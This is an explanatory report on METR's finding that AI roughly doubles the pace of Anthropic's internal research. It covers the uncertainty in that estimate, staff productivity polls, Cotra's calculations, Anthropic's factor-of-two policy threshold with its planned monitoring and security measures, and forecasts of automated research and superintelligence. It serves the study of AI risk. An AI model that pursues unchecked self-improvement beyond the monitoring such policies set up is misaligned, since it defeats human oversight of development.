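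Unreleased models make a large difference to METR's figure for the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

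Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress has not changed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this a valid reading of the public data but thinks the internal models rule it out. Those models do make a lasting change more likely than a single jump, but outsiders cannot test them, so a sceptic has to either trust Anthropic's scores or set them aside.

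### How the figure depends on the method

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

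A made-up example shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose three models, released a year apart, pass 50, 73 and 95 per cent of the same tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the two yearly gains are 23 and 22 points, and progress has not accelerated. But if most tasks are of middling difficulty and only a few are very hard, a model needs a lot of extra ability to pass those few. A common way to allow for this is to measure ability as

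ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of tasks passed. The three models then score 0, 1.0 and 2.9, so the second gain is about twice the first. The same test results can therefore mean no acceleration or a doubling, and the pass rates alone cannot settle which scale is right.

METR acknowledges that its baseline, Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the index had risen by 10 points a year when 12 would have been normal, a later rise of 19 a year would be 1.6 times the normal rate, not 1.9. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which are the tasks where models improve fastest. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how fast a model's practical effects were growing.

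A change of method can also double the rate of progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures covering the whole field from 2023 onwards. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. METR's comparison period probably includes Anthropic models of both kinds, so a little of the later increase could come from the switch to reasoning models. But reasoning models were no longer new by October 2025, so they are a poor explanation for a line that became steeper then.

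### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power each year, but it also did so before October 2025, so the old rate already reflected that steady growth.

Hiring, new data and a research breakthrough are harder to rule out. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that any of these may have started the speed-up but that they cannot account for how long it has lasted. This is convincing for a single breakthrough or a new collection of data, which would raise scores once and then leave them rising at the old rate. It is less convincing for hiring, which can continue for as long as the company has money. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor,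 and the staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

METR thinks other causes probably contributed a good deal to the speed-up of late 2025, but it attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and most of the reasoning behind it is redacted, so it deserves less weight than the 1.9 figure.

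AI has sped up AI research mostly by assisting people. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", though METR heard of early signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

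If METR is right, a laboratory can double its pace while people still make the most important contributions, so the acceleration is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Anthropic wrote of such self-improvement in June, "We are not there yet," and METR's account of how the work is done in October is consistent with that.

### Why staff report being twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort, by clicking an emoji, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

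People are not good at noticing how much time a tool saves them. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others (summary reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than current ones, so the trial is a poor guide to how much time AI saves now, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's own estimates.

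AI may also increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Someone who makes three charts in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but the second and third charts may add little value. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to think that even these figures were too high. The March 2025 estimate covers the same months in which the trial found that AI slowed programmers down, though the trial studied a different group doing different work.

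METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and that the framing could have affected the answers. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that risk was low. The October polls pointed the other way, but they have much the same weaknesses.

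Even if a report of 12 were perfectly accurate, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from a doubling of the company's speed and works backwards to the productivity it would require.

1. **From total progress to better methods.** A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. AI has sped up only the methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, then doubling the total means going from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3, so progress in methods must triple. If methods contributed two thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not explain the whole increase.
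2. **From better methods to researchers' work.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. With the same computing power, researchers must do 4 times as much work to double progress in methods and 9 times as much to triple it.
3. **Harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. After some months of this, Cotra puts the necessary gain at about 10 times.

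The same calculation can start from the poll results. If researchers really do 12 times as much work, methods improve √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. If methods used to contribute half of all progress, overall progress becomes (3.5 + 1)/2, or about 2.2, times as fast, and rather less once ideas get harder to find.

Cotra remarks that her 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The match only weakly supports either number, because hers depends heavily on the second step. Tripling the progress in methods would take only 4.8 times the work if labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 39 times the work with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible.

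Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated researchers' productivity from their code instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as before, and Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' productivity. He had to assume that each line was still as good and as concise, although Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

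### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has committed itself to treating a doubling of progress as a warning sign. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it plans as its models become more capable. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company will have met the threshold when two things are true:

- Overall progress is going, or the company expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
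- The cause is plausibly AI that automates research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By that point, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. If the threshold arrives earlier than estimated, these protections could come too late.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up AI research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, as Brinsa recounts, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than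 two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's published position then moved closer to METR's. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7. On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic amended the papers for its planned share sale to say that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, reports that the company based this on its expectations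 for future models, not its current ones. The company also admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it had happened.

On 6 November, Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She and Anthropic disagree partly about how fast progress is now. No available measurement is precise enough to settle this. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish a company at 1.97 from one at 2.03.

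The baseline is also in dispute. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's best sustained stretch before AI was a quarter faster than that period's average, METR's 1.9 falls to 1.5. The second condition can also be read in two ways. If AI only has to be the plausible main cause, a doubling in which AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase is enough. The same doubling counts as only 1.8, short of the threshold, if AI has to account for all of it. Cotra's summary supports the looser reading.

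McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood in relation to the policy. To be useful, the analysis would need to include the baseline and how much of the increase Anthropic credits to AI, as well as a single multiple.

### What each forecast dates

Forecasts of "the threshold" often seem to conflict because they predict different events. Some predict when progress will reach a certain rate, others when a job will be automated, and others when a system will surpass people.

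Anthropic's best-known forecast is that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety group Redwood Research, examines what would have to exist by then. Anthropic sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and its description includes a system that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. But the company did not make clear whether its date was for the first system that roughly fits the description or for one in the middle of the range, so two people could agree on every test result for a model in spring 2027 and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

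Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude "leads". He expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The share is measured in hours of work, and Claude probably took over the easiest work first, so automating the last part may take longer than the trend suggests.

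The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. This is a target rather than a prediction. A system that did this under human direction would arguably meet it, even if the system couldn't replace the people directing it.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share filing | Progress twice as fast because of AI | Possibly imminent in November 2026 |
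| Anthropic, discussed by Redwood Research | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | Research there is nearly all automated | End of 2027, plausibly |
| Cotra, if acceleration compounds | Superintelligence | By about November 2027 |
| OpenAI | A model that can advance AI research | March 2028 (target) |

Cotra's date for superintelligence in the table is only about a year after METR's report. She presents it as a naive extrapolation, which holds only if faster research keeps making research faster. Compounding can make the dates this short. Suppose Anthropic now makes in 12 months the progress that used to take two years, and each such step doubles the pace. The next step takes 6 months, the one after that 3, and all the steps together, however many there are, fit within 24 months. If each step raises the pace by only half, the steps take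 12 months, 8 months and a little over 5, and they all fit within 36 months. If the pace stops rising, every step takes 12 months. Reaching superintelligence within a year requires faster compounding than in the first case, or fairly little progress left to make.

METR's public figure is consistent with both of these cases. It compares the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so a steady pace of 1.9 would produce the same figure as one that climbed throughout the year. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had risen further, which favours compounding, but the details are not public.

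METR also saw no evidence of a significant obstacle in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these possible obstacles. Lambert expects the same obstacles to keep progress close to linear.

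METR's findings have led several people to expect faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Cotra consulted for her essay, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. thezvi calculates that a doubling in October 2026 is several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that many people had considered extreme. Cotra thinks the result points to a much earlier date than most outside researchers, including the AI Futures Project, had projected. thezvi changed his expectations only slightly, because he had believed the laboratories' earlier hints.

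These revisions should count as one piece of evidence, since they are all based on the same assessment of one company. If METR misjudged the redacted material, everyone who relied on its assessment will have revised their forecasts too far in the same direction. The forecasters also responded to different parts of the assessment. Greenblatt's forecast was about the present rate, which METR estimated directly, whereas Cotra's date depends mostly on whether that rate will keep rising.

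Another year of scores on the same index would help settle the factual disagreement between Lambert and those who expect compounding. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year, a steady pace would add about 19 more by October 2027. Continued doubling of the kind in the example would add 38 or more, because the second year would begin at twice the pace. A gain near 19 would be strong evidence against superintelligence by that date, but people could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its factor of two in 2026.
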